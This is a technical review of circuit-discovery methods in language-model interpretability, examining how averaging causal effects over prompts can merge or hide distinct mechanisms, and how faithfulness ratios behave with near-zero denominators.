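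Rai and colleagues suggest that one-way transfers may occur because one mechanism contains the other or because the two partly overlap. But their scoring rule could also produce these transfers. It penalises circuits only for scoring too low, so a circuit that greatly exaggerates the model's behaviour still passes. For example, Qwen's circuit for lists of eight objects counted as transferring successfully to lists of two with a faithfulness of 1.98, almost double the full model's effect.

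Some circuits are also better than others. In GPT-2 small, the BABA circuit scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59. On BABA prompts, the ABBA circuit scored only 0.52, against 0.85 for the BABA circuit. On a mixture of both orders, the BABA circuit scored 0.85, while the circuit found on the mixture scored 0.73. A variant's own circuit is therefore not always the best available standard. The noise floor doesn't account for this, because Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts without finding new circuits.

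They regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Four come from IOI, including the change from names to labels such as "Person X", which failed in both directions in all three models. The other three compare the last position in entity binding with an earlier one. Some of these failures were narrow. In Qwen, for example, the circuit for the eighth object fell short by 5.9 points on prompts about the fourth object, just above the floor of 5.3.

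Edge overlap would have predicted these transfer results poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. Even circuits from two halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58.

### Clustering prompts by their effects

Rai and colleagues had to choose the variants in advance for these tests. Their main proposal, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, looks for groups in the measured effects instead. It adds a grouping step to the usual procedure because, as they show, a single circuit can be faithful to a mixture of two quite different tasks. The version they tested works as follows:

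1. Score every edge separately on each prompt, using a gradient approximation.
2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of edges that makes up 99% of the total absolute score. Record a 1 for each edge in this set and a 0 for every other edge.
3. Compress each prompt's list, which has up to about a million entries, into 20 numbers that preserve the main differences between prompts (principal component analysis).
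4. Sort the prompts into K groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each prompt in the group with the nearest average.
5. Average the edge scores within each group and build one circuit from each set of averages.
6. Run every circuit on held-out prompts of every kind.

If the groups reflect real differences in how the model works, each circuit should do well on some kinds of prompts and badly on others. For comparison, Rai and colleagues also built circuits from random groups of the same sizes.

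On mixtures of different tasks, the method produced groups that each contained prompts from only one task in all three models, although the algorithm had no access to the task labels. In GPT-2 small, the circuits from the sequence-completion groups were faithful on sequence completion, but their faithfulness was close to zero on almost all IOI prompts. The IOI circuits showed the reverse. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks.

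Variants of a single task are harder to separate. Rai and colleagues first examined the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had not transferred in either direction. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The resulting circuits were less clear-cut. Different circuits covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, and a fifth pair showed a weaker form of this pattern. Random groups produced a boundary between the variants in two pairs. For the remaining 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently reveal more structure than random groups did.

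In GPT-2 small, the method put most ABBA prompts in one group and most BABA prompts in another, which matches the ACC++ finding that name order matters in that model. In Qwen and Llama, it put both orders in the same group, so a grouping found in a small model may not hold in a larger one.

Groups that separate cleanly may not need separate circuits. In Llama, clustering perfectly separated sums such as "10 + 50 =" from sums phrased as questions, yet the circuit for each format had a faithfulness of at least 0.90 on the other. The cross-evaluation in step 6 is essential because a researcher who looked only at the groups would have reported two circuits where either one was enough.

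### How many groups?

The k-means algorithm returns as many groups as the researcher requests. For the mixtures of tasks, Rai and colleagues chose this number with the gap statistic, which compares how tightly the prompts cluster with how tightly random points would cluster. The method gave 7 groups for the 6 variants in GPT-2 small and 11 groups for the 13 variants in Llama.

Within single tasks, the gap statistic gave a median of ten groups, though there were only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set K to the known number of variants. They acknowledge that the within-task results show only what the method can recover when K is right. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know the right number. The number of groups also depends on the clustering algorithm. On the same mixture of tasks in Qwen, four versions of the method gave 7, 8, 12 and 13 groups.

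Ten groups may not be a mistake, since a model could handle prompts from one variant in several ways. But smaller groups give less precise averages. If we divide 1,000 prompts equally into ten groups and the effects vary as much within each group as they did overall, each group average has a standard error about 3.2 times that of the overall average and predicts the effects no better.

### Groups in noise and groups in a gradual change

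Clustering can separate prompts even when the effect is the same on all of them. Suppose patching an edge has a true effect of 0.5 on every prompt, and the gradient approximation adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. If we rank the prompts by measured effect and split them at the median, the two groups will have averages of about 0.66 and 0.34. The difference between them will account for 64% of the variance in the measured effects, although it comes only from error. If we then measured the effects exactly by patching, both groups would average 0.5.

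Random errors can't explain why the groups in Rai and colleagues' experiments matched the tasks so well, but errors that depend on the wording might explain some of the finer splits. Repeating the grouping with another scoring method would be a useful check, and the results could differ a lot. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) built circuits from attention heads and MLPs with two fast approximations and found an average overlap of only 0.23 between the two methods' circuits for the same task.

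Real effects can also vary gradually, without forming groups. Splitting a smooth bell curve in the middle produces the same 64% as in the example above, even if every measurement is exact. Entity binding in Qwen seems to vary gradually. Circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions. Clustering isolated the first and last positions but scattered the six between them across the other groups. For such a task, a graph of the effect at each position would be more informative than a few group averages.

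Prompts that weren't used to form the groups provide a better test. Rai and colleagues set aside about a fifth of each dataset for this purpose, but they don't specify how to assign a new prompt to a group. Choosing the circuit that fits the prompt best would create the same problem as Wu and Barez's best-of-N method, in which a circuit can succeed by luck. Rai and colleagues used a score of this kind only to check that their circuits covered all the prompts. A stricter test would be to assign each new prompt by a rule fixed beforehand and check whether the group's average predicts the prompt's effect better than the overall average does.

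Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms. For most pairs of variants within a task, their comparison with random groups does not support a stronger claim.

### Heads or neurons?

Whether two prompts belong together also depends on which parts of the network we compare. Li and Subramani scored 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the top 10% of components as its circuit. They measured what share of a typical circuit's components appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task.

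The median was 88.6% when the components were whole attention heads and MLPs, but 3.9% when they were single neurons. The prompts for a task therefore look like one group at the level of heads and MLPs, while almost every prompt looks like a separate case at the level of neurons.

Heads and MLPs may be too coarse for this purpose, because different tasks share most of them. Ablating the heads and MLPs that recurred in a task's circuits reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating those that recurred in another task's circuits. The recurring neurons were much more specific to their task, but they were too small a part of each prompt's circuit to account for how the model handles the prompt as a whole.

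## Whether an average effect can hide different mechanisms

Very different collections of effects can have the same mean. Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023) show this with two sets of four graphs, in which the average effect is the same in every graph but the individual effects vary in different ways. They compare these graphs to Anscombe's 1973 quartet, which makes a similar point about correlation. For networks, made-up examples with only two kinds of prompt are enough to show how an average can mislead and what else to measure to detect the problem.

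### Effects that cancel

Suppose patching a head raises the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The average effect is 0, the same as for a head with no effect on any prompt. A method that ranks components by their average effect will leave this head out of the circuit, even though patching it changes the logit difference on every prompt.

The standard deviation of the effects is 2 for this head and 0 for an idle one, so it can be used to distinguish them. But it can't be used to determine whether the cancellation is a problem. The cancellation is harmless if the component merely favours "Mary", as in the earlier example. If the sign of the effect depends on the order of the names instead, the head helps with one kind of sentence and hinders the other, and the average hides this difference within the task. To tell these cases apart, a researcher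 has to check which prompts have positive effects and which have negative ones.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) first rank neurons by the mean of their effects plus one standard deviation. They want to favour neurons whose effects are both large and consistent, but adding the standard deviation rewards inconsistency. A neuron with effects of +2 and −2 would score 2 and rank above a neuron with an effect of 1.5 on every prompt. The rule could therefore select neurons whose effects cancel across prompts. Naganna and colleagues then rank the best 2,000 candidates in each layer by their exact average effects alone, so the cancelling neuron would drop out at that stage.

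A circuit's errors on different prompts can also cancel in its average score. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which avoids this by comparing two sets of output probabilities and counting any deviation as an error. But it also responds to changes in the output that are unrelated to the task.

### Heads that take turns

Two heads can have the same average effects whether they both contribute on the same prompts or each contributes on different ones. The table shows how far the logit difference falls when we patch head A or head B in three imaginary networks.

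| Network | Half of the prompts | Other half | Average for each head | Standard deviation for each head | Covariance of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 1, B: 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating | A: 2, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| In step | A: 2, B: 2 | A: 0, B: 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A circuit built from the averages would treat all three networks alike. The standard deviation separates the sharing network from the others. To distinguish alternating heads from heads that work in step, we also need the covariance, which is negative if one head tends to have a large effect where the other has a small one. (Overdetermination is a different problem, because there both components support the answer on the same prompt.)

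The difference between the two networks matters to anyone who wants to remove a head. Suppose the logit difference is 1.5 on every prompt, and deleting head A lowers it by the amount in the table. The average then falls to 0.5 in both networks. The sharing network has 0.5 left on every prompt, so its accuracy stays at 100%. The alternating network keeps 1.5 on half of the prompts but falls to −0.5 on the other half, which it now gets wrong, so its accuracy drops to 50%.

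If different heads have effects on different prompts, the average may completely hide a head that matters on only a few. A head with an effect of 2 on 5% of prompts and none on the rest has an average effect of 0.1, so it ranks below a head with an effect of 0.15 on every prompt. Rai and colleagues warn that averaging may recover only part of a mechanism that operates on few prompts. Gelman and colleagues note that variation in effects also helps explain why average effects are often much smaller than researchers expect.

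### Multiplying two averages

An indirect effect has two steps. Changing the prompt shifts the mediator by some amount, a, and each unit of that shift changes the output by some amount, b. If the output responds to the mediator in a straight line, the indirect effect on that prompt is a·b. The average over prompts is

E[a·b] = E[a]·E[b] + Cov(a, b)

Cov(a, b), the covariance between the two steps, is positive if the output tends to be more sensitive to the mediator on prompts with a larger shift, and negative if it tends to be less sensitive on those prompts. Multiplying the two averages gives the average indirect effect only if the covariance is zero.

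| (a, b) on half of the prompts | (a, b) on the other half | Product of averages | Covariance | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the row with (2, 0) and (0, 2), the new prompt changes the mediator only in cases where the output does not depend on it, so no prompt has an indirect effect. The product of the averages is still 1. In the next row, this product has the wrong sign for every prompt. In the last row, the mediator does not change on average, but every prompt has an indirect effect of 1.

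Social scientists often estimate the average effect of a cause on a mediator in one regression and the average effect of the mediator on the outcome in another, and then multiply the two. The product is correct if both effects are the same for everyone, but it can be wrong when they vary, even if each regression is unbiased. In *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects*, Glynn (2012) called this mistake the product fallacy and traced the popularity of such methods largely to a 1986 paper by Baron and Kenny with more than 20,000 citations. Robins and Greenland had warned about varying effects in 1992, and Bullock, Green and Ha made a similar argument to psychologists in 2010.

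Glynn's main example is a 2002 study by Fish, who asked whether the subordination of women helped explain why countries with an Islamic religious tradition had lower democracy scores. Fish used the number of men per 100 women as the mediator. In the regressions, the religious tradition raised this number by 4.619, and each additional man lowered the democracy score by 0.062, so the product method gives an indirect effect of about −0.287. Glynn then imagined two equally common types of country. In one, the tradition changes the sex ratio, which hardly affects democracy. In the other, the tradition hardly changes the sex ratio, although the ratio does affect democracy. The product method would still give a negative indirect effect, even though the true indirect effect is about zero in every country.

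This was a hypothetical case, but the data showed that the effects varied. When Glynn split the countries by income, the estimated effect on the sex ratio was 25.2 in the richest fifth and 2.3 in the rest. The averages of the two steps were roughly similar to Fish's estimates, but the estimate of the indirect effect changed considerably. Glynn could not measure the covariance itself, because that would require knowing both effects for each country.

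In a network, we can measure both steps on every prompt. Attribution patching multiplies the shift by the slope for each prompt, so averaging the products avoids the fallacy. But a researcher could still commit it by combining two separate results. Suppose one experiment finds that changing "nurse" to "man" shifts a neuron strongly on average, and another finds that the neuron has a large average effect on the pronoun. The neuron still may not carry the word's effect on the pronoun, because the prompts where the word shifts the neuron may not be the ones where the neuron affects the pronoun.

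The order of averaging also matters when researchers replace a component's value. Mean ablation inserts the component's average value, while resample ablation inserts values from other prompts and averages the resulting effects. McGrath and colleagues point out that the two operations are quite different. For example, suppose a neuron's value is −1 on half of the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the output is the square of that value, so it is always 1. Mean ablation sets the neuron to 0 and lowers the output to 0, but resample ablation inserts either −1 or 1 and leaves the output at 1.

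### Values from unrelated prompts

Medical researchers have a popular way to avoid the cross-world assumption behind natural effects. They give each person a mediator value drawn at random from the values that people have under the treatment, instead of the value that this particular person would have had. If G(x′) is a random draw from the mediator's values under x′, and G(x) is a draw from its values under x, the randomised interventional indirect effect is

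E[Y(x, G(x′))] − E[Y(x, G(x))]

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proposed that any measure of mediation should, at a minimum, be zero if no individual has an indirect effect. The average natural indirect effect always meets this requirement, because an average of zeros is zero. Miles proved that the interventional indirect effect can fail it when the treatment also changes a third factor that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Researchers turn to the interventional effect when such a factor exists, because they cannot determine the natural effect from the data.

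Miles's counterexample has the same structure as the (2, 0) and (0, 2) prompts. In a simple version, a new HIV drug would make half of the patients start taking their pills regularly, but this would not change the course of their infection. The other half would not take either drug regularly, although doing so would cure them. The new drug therefore cures nobody through better adherence. But suppose we assign each patient an adherence level drawn at random from those under the new drug. Half of the second group, or a quarter of all patients, would then take their pills and be cured. If we drew from the adherence levels under the old drug, none of them would be. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.25, and Miles showed that such cases can come arbitrarily close to this figure in either direction.

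VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated this kind of case in 2017 but thought it would arise only in "extremely unusual settings", where the two groups do not overlap at all. Miles replied that ruling it out requires an additional assumption. Even if some overlap is guaranteed, the interventional effect can be positive when no individual effect is positive, much as the product of averages is positive for the (3, −1) and (−1, 3) prompts. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) accepts Miles's criticism and proposes another type of intervention to avoid the problem.

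Patching in values from unrelated prompts can cause the same problem in a network. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes resample ablation, which takes the component's value from an independently drawn input, from counterfactual ablation, which takes it from a neutral input matched to the base prompt. Suppose the mediator is 0 on every base prompt. On half of the prompts, the matched counterfactual raises the mediator to 2, but the output does not depend on it. On the other half, the matched counterfactual leaves the mediator at 0, but the output would rise by 2 for each unit of the mediator. Patching from the matched prompt therefore never changes the output. If we patch from a random counterfactual prompt instead, the sensitive prompts receive a value of 2 half of the time, and their output then rises by 4. The average effect over all prompts is 1, the product of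 the mediator's average change and the output's average change per unit of the mediator, even though the indirect effect with matched counterfactuals is zero on every prompt.

Whether this is an error depends on the question. A sum often has no natural counterfactual, so Rai and colleagues pair "10 + 50 =" with an unrelated sum such as "27 + 13 =". If the unit is this pair of prompts, the patched run gives the pair's exact natural indirect effect, the part of the effect of replacing the whole sum that passes through the component. The result would mislead only someone who took it as the effect of a narrower change, such as altering one of the two numbers.

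McGrath and colleagues consider patching from other prompts probably the most principled kind of ablation, because the network produces the inserted values naturally and because researchers can control for other differences by choosing which prompts supply them. In the example above, the false effect disappears if we take values only from prompts of the same type, but we have to know the types first.

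The problem now also concerns researchers who train networks. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) use interventional effects to train networks that explain their outputs through human concepts. A bird classifier might report "has red plumage" for every cardinal while its prediction depends on the crest. To discourage this, the training penalises the network if replacing the value of a concept absent from the image changes the output. A second model, trained on the network's own concept values, supplies the replacements. It takes the input into account, which should make a mismatch less likely than drawing values from the whole population would, but how well this works depends on the quality of the second model. Rountree and colleagues use a separate estimator, without this model, for the effects they report.

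### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

Rai and colleagues tested whether a real circuit can combine two mechanisms without this being visible in the score. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 600 prompts, half sums and half entity-binding prompts about which object is in which box. They built one circuit from the averaged scores, again with 5% of the edges, and compared its faithfulness on each task with that of circuits found on one task alone.

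| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless for the other task. But the circuit from the mixture is as faithful on addition as the addition circuit, and more faithful on entity binding than the entity-binding circuit. Someone who saw only its scores would have no reason to suspect that it combines two mechanisms.

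Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Since all the circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit contains 83% of the entity-binding circuit but only 43% of the addition circuit. It still does equally well on addition, which suggests that addition needs far less than 5% of the network and that the mixed circuit had room for both mechanisms.

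This is the same effect as in the alternating network, on a larger scale. An edge that matters only for addition loses about half of its average score when half of the prompts are about boxes, but it can still outrank the many edges that matter for neither task. The tasks don't need to be equally common for this to happen. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with sequence completion in different proportions. When IOI made up only 30% of the prompts, the circuit found on the mixture was 88% as faithful on IOI as a circuit found on IOI alone, and at 40% it was equally faithful.

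Rai and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten combinations of a model and a pair of tasks. Every circuit from an equal mixture of two tasks scored at least 0.46 on both, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. But some tasks were less distinct. In Llama, for example, the sequence-completion circuit scored 0.55 on addition, so the mixture of those two tasks is weaker evidence that averaging combines separate mechanisms.

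The result also depends on how researchers score the edges. With a cruder gradient approximation, the pattern held in only seven of nine combinations. One exception was the mixture of addition and entity binding in Llama, where the circuit effectively covered only addition, scoring 0.71 on it and 0.08 on entity binding. When Rai and colleagues patched every edge directly, which they had enough compute to do only in GPT-2 small, the circuit from the mixture of IOI and sequence completion again worked on both tasks, with scores of 0.84 and 0.46.

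The experiment shows that averaging can merge mechanisms and that a high faithfulness score doesn't rule this out. But sums and boxes are obviously different tasks, so we can't infer from it how often averaging merges mechanisms in ordinary datasets.

### Many rules for arithmetic

Arithmetic is a more realistic case, because researchers usually treat it as one task or as four, one for each basic operation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B. They patched each attention head and MLP with its value from another, randomly chosen arithmetic problem and averaged the effects over prompts. The resulting circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operations. It consists of a few heads, which copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, and MLPs, which produce the answer there from the middle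 layers on.

At this level, the model seems to have a single method for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues then measured the effects of individual neurons and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. For a given operation, 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, and many of them responded only to certain numbers. One neuron is active mainly when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of answers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even or when the two numbers are the same.

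Nikankin and colleagues call such rules heuristics and argue that the model combines many of them. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron might raise the logit of every answer between 150 and 180, while another might raise the logit of every even answer. Each neuron raises the logit of 158 only slightly, but many such neurons together make it the most likely answer. An automatic test matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic.

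They tested this account in two ways. First, they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic. Accuracy on the prompts it applies to fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. Second, they used only the numbers in a prompt to predict which heuristics should apply to it, and switched off some of the neurons for those heuristics. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. The neurons that matter therefore vary from prompt to prompt in a partly predictable way.

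An average over prompts describes such a neuron badly. If the answers in a dataset were spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, the neuron for results from 150 to 180 would be useful on about 3% of prompts. If its effect were 2 on those prompts and 0 on the others, its average effect would be about 0.06, which is not its effect on any prompt. Ranking neurons by average effect would also favour broad heuristics over narrow ones. Nikankin and colleagues used 100 prompts per operation to find the circuit, so they may have missed some narrow heuristics that were important on very few prompts.

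Arithmetic also combines two of the imaginary networks, because different heuristics apply to different numbers and several heuristics support the answer to each sum. This overlap is probably why accuracy fell by only 29 points when one heuristic was missing. Nikankin and colleagues also found that some neurons stay inactive on prompts where their heuristic should apply. To describe the arrangement, we would need to know each neuron's effect as a function of the two numbers and which neurons act together.

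*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a disagreement over whether language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics or with general algorithms. Researchers who favor the second view point to evidence of, for example, an algorithm that represents numbers as points on a helix and adds them by rotation, like the hands of a clock. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features play a part but regard them as only one component of a larger mechanism. If a general algorithm does most of the arithmetic, the differences between neurons may reflect different parts of one calculation more than different methods for different sums.

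The mechanism may vary less between formats of the same problem than between different sums. Naganna and colleagues wrote the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a small set of neurons that was important in all three formats. Where a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the values of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. They looked only at the later layers and the final token, so the model may still process the formats differently in earlier layers or at earlier tokens. But the result suggests that averaging over formats at this stage of the calculation would hide less variation in the mechanism than averaging over numbers.

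### What an average does establish

An average effect correctly gives the mean change that an intervention causes over the stated prompts. If patching a head changes the logit difference by +2 and −2 equally often, the mean logit difference stays the same. But this applies only to the measure averaged. The alternating heads show that the mean change in logit difference doesn't determine the change in accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that an average effect doesn't extend to prompts outside the experiment's distribution.

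A nonzero average natural indirect effect also proves that the component mediates an effect on at least one prompt. If we know the largest effect, we can also work out the minimum share of prompts with a positive effect. For example, if the average is 1 and no prompt has an effect above 2, at least half of the prompts must have a positive effect. An average of zero doesn't prove that any prompt has an effect of zero.

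If the effect is constant, the average is also the effect on every prompt. Otherwise, the standard deviation shows how far we can rely on it. For effects with a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, a standard inequality limits the share of prompts on which the effect is zero or has the opposite sign to the mean:

share ≤ σ² / (σ² + μ²)

If the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, at most 1% of the prompts can be exceptions of this kind. If it is half the mean, as Méloux and colleagues often found for edges in GPT-2 small, the limit is 20%. If it equals the mean, the limit is 50%, which is the share of prompts on which each of the alternating heads has no effect.

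## How much of the spread across prompts is real, and how to report it

The spread of an effect across prompts depends partly on how we measure the effect. Many papers divide the effect by another quantity from the same prompt, for example to find what share of the total effect passes through a head or how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces. Dividing can hide differences between prompts, and it can also create very large differences that have little to do with the network, because the denominator is close to zero on some prompts.

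### Three prompts and three averages

Suppose three prompts have total effects of 4, 4 and 0.1, and the indirect effects through one head are 2, 2 and 0.3. The head's share of the total effect is then 0.5, 0.5 and 3. We can summarise these shares in at least three ways:

- The mean of the ratios is (0.5 + 0.5 + 3) / 3 = 1.33.
- The ratio of the means is (2 + 2 + 0.3) / (4 + 4 + 0.1) = 0.53.
- The median ratio is 0.5.

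The mean of the ratios is the average share with every prompt weighted equally, even a prompt with almost no total effect. It is also unstable. If the smallest total effect were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the mean would change from 1.33 to −0.67.

The ratio of the means is the share of the combined total effect that passes through the head. It is an average of the three ratios weighted by each prompt's total effect, so the prompt with a total effect of 0.1 gets a weight of about 1%. The median is the share on a typical prompt, and it would stay at 0.5 even if the largest ratio were 300 instead of 3.

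Dividing by the total effect can also remove variation. If the total effects on three prompts are 4, 2 and 1 logits and the head's indirect effects are 2, 1 and 0.5, the head's share is half on every prompt, but its effect in logits varies fourfold. The share is the better measure of whether the head plays the same part on every prompt, but the effect in logits is needed to know how much the output would change without the head.

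Researchers also have to decide whether to take absolute values before or after averaging. Suppose the same numbers come from a circuit that reproduces effects of 2, 2 and 0.3 on three prompts whose total effects are 4, 4 and 0.1. The circuit falls short by 50% on the first two prompts and overshoots by 200% on the third. If we take absolute values before averaging, the mean error is 100%. If we average first, the errors partly cancel and the mean is 33%. The ratio of the means gives an error of 47%.

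Taking absolute values before averaging over prompts measures how far off the circuit is on each prompt, in either direction, while taking them after averaging measures how much too strong or too weak it is overall. The same choice affects an edge's importance score, and taking absolute values first also prevents random errors from cancelling. If an edge has no effect but its approximate scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average absolute score will be about 0.16 no matter how many prompts we use.

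### Average ratios in the gender experiments

Vig and colleagues measured relative changes because the raw pronoun ratios varied so much across templates. When they put "woman" into their 17 templates, the probability of "she" was between 2.5 and 45.1 times that of "he". With "man", the probability of "he" was between 3.0 and 55.4 times that of "she".

Their average total effect is a mean of ratios:

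average total effect = mean of [y(x′) / y(x) − 1]

Here y is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. Each average covers the 2,873 prompts about professions, minus those that use one of 11 words that are gendered by definition, such as "actress". The averages ranged from 97 in GPT-2 large to 225 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version. In the gender-neutral experiment with "person" and "they", the averages for the four smaller models were about 8 to 13, with standard deviations below 10.

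Vig and colleagues attribute these smaller, steadier effects to the low but consistent baseline probability of "they". In the smallest model, the probability of "they" after "The [profession] said that" ranged from 0.2% to 4.2%, while the probability of "he" ranged from 1.1% to 31.8%. Vig and colleagues suggest that the model rarely uses "they" for one person, and that most of the word's probability comes from sentences where it refers to a group.

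This is probably only part of the explanation. When we divide by a baseline, its relative variation matters, which is similar in the two cases (21-fold for "they" and 29-fold for "he"). The gendered measure also has a ratio as its baseline, so if "he" is unusually unlikely on a prompt and "she" unusually likely, the baseline becomes very small and the effect very large.

A few prompts with very large effects can dominate the mean. If an intervention multiplies the pronoun ratio by 10 on one prompt and by 1,000 on another, the proportional changes are 9 and 999, with a mean of 504. If we average the logarithms of the multipliers instead, the typical multiplier is 100. Vig and colleagues used logarithms when they compared the effects with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is, and found correlations between 0.35 and 0.45.

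The overall averages also combine groups of professions that can differ greatly. In GPT-2 small, the published averages are 129 for stereotypically female professions, 15 for stereotypically male ones and 112 overall. Vig and colleagues suggest that the female professions are more strongly stereotyped, but the two labels may be swapped. Their list has 130 male professions and only 29 female ones, so the overall average should be closer to the male figure. In GPT-2 medium, the two averages are much closer, at 121 and 95.

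In their other experiments, where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, Vig and colleagues mainly reported results for a filtered dataset. They removed every example with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the positive ones. For the smallest model, this left 61 of 160 examples and raised the average total effect from 0.012 to 0.118. If those 61 were three-quarters of the positive examples, there were about 81 positive examples, so roughly half of the original examples had a zero or negative effect. For GPT-2 XL, where 101 examples remained, the same calculation gives about one in six. This filter makes sense for finding where a model produces a bias, since examples without the bias can't help with that, but the filtered average can't show how often the bias occurs.

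### One circuit with many scores

Whether one averages or divides first also matters for the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested this circuit with several versions of the faithfulness measure. In their definition, faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

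Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% is a ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues calculated the percentage for each prompt and then averaged, the results were substantially higher. A few prompts could cause this difference. If 999 prompts average 87% and one scores 30,000%, the mean of all 1,000 is 117%.

Miller and colleagues found several outlier scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts. They argued that a circuit with such varied scores may have a good average partly because prompts where it overshoots offset prompts where it falls short.

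Other details of the method also changed the scores. Wang and colleagues ablated whole attention heads outside the circuit, at specified positions in the sentence. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, which fits the definition of the circuit better, the median score was well above 100%. Replacing the ablated values with values from individual prompts instead of averages lowered the scores. Computing those averages from more prompts raised the scores. BABA sentences had higher scores than ABBA sentences, whether the researchers averaged or divided first.

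### Near-zero denominators

Wu and colleagues argue that most of the variation between single prompts is harmless. They use a measure called unfaithfulness:

U = |Q_c − Q| / |Q|

Unfaithfulness measures the mismatch between Q, the full model's total effect on a prompt, and Q_c, the effect that the circuit reproduces. A value of 0 is a perfect match. One experiment on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small used a separate circuit of about 826 edges for each prompt. Most of the circuits had low unfaithfulness, but one had a value of about 20. Each circuit was based only on its own prompt's scores, so averaging over other prompts can't have caused the high value.

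On the same prompt, a circuit with just 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, while some larger ones reached about 80, even though a larger circuit contains more of the network. Wu and colleagues argue that this happens because a single prompt provides only one number to match, and a small circuit can match it by luck while computing something quite different. They therefore also use a pessimistic version of the measure, which takes the worst value among circuits of a given size or larger. By this measure, the 31-edge circuit also scores about 80.

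A fairly small error can produce a score of 80 if the total effect is close to zero. Suppose the total effect on a prompt is to change the gap between the plural and singular verbs' probabilities by 0.1 percentage points, and the circuit changes it by 8.1 points. The circuit is off by 8 points, which is 80 times the total effect.

To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues compared unfaithfulness with the unnormalised error, |Q_c − Q|. Unfaithfulness tended to be higher on prompts with small total effects, and the unnormalised error on prompts with large ones. The first correlation is weak evidence by itself, because dividing by the total effect tends to create it. The second is better evidence, since it shows that prompts with extreme scores do not generally have large errors.

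The pattern mostly held for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M. But on Greater-Than, the unnormalised error rose with the total effect and then fell, so Wu and colleagues left out the top 30% of each template's range of total effects when they calculated this correlation. Many of the correlations were not statistically significant, which they attribute partly to templates on which nearly every circuit did well.

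They also asked why circuits of the same size capture a smaller share of the total effect when that effect is small. They found that on prompts with a larger total effect, the most important edges contribute much more, while minor edges contribute about the same. Suppose the edges in a circuit contribute 3.0 on one prompt and all other edges contribute 0.5, while on a second prompt they contribute 0.1 and 0.3. The circuit misses 14% of the total effect on the first prompt (0.5 of 3.5) and 75% on the second (0.3 of 0.4), although its unnormalised error is smaller on the second.

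Wu and colleagues therefore recommend the ratio of means for a whole dataset. It gives little weight to prompts with small total effects, and it matches the usual way of building a circuit, which averages edge scores before selecting edges. But it also lets errors on different prompts cancel. To avoid both problems, we could add up the absolute errors before dividing:

Σ |Q_c − Q| / Σ |Q|

Suppose three prompts have total effects of 4, 4 and 0.1 and circuit effects of 2, 2 and 0.3. The absolute differences between the total and circuit effects sum to 4.2, which is 52% of the summed total effects, 8.1. No single prompt dominates this result, and errors in opposite directions do not cancel.

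### The variation that survives

Wu and colleagues' argument is convincing for the most extreme scores. A faithfulness of 30,000% on some prompt probably comes from dividing an ordinary error by a tiny denominator, so it is poor evidence that the model handles that prompt unusually.

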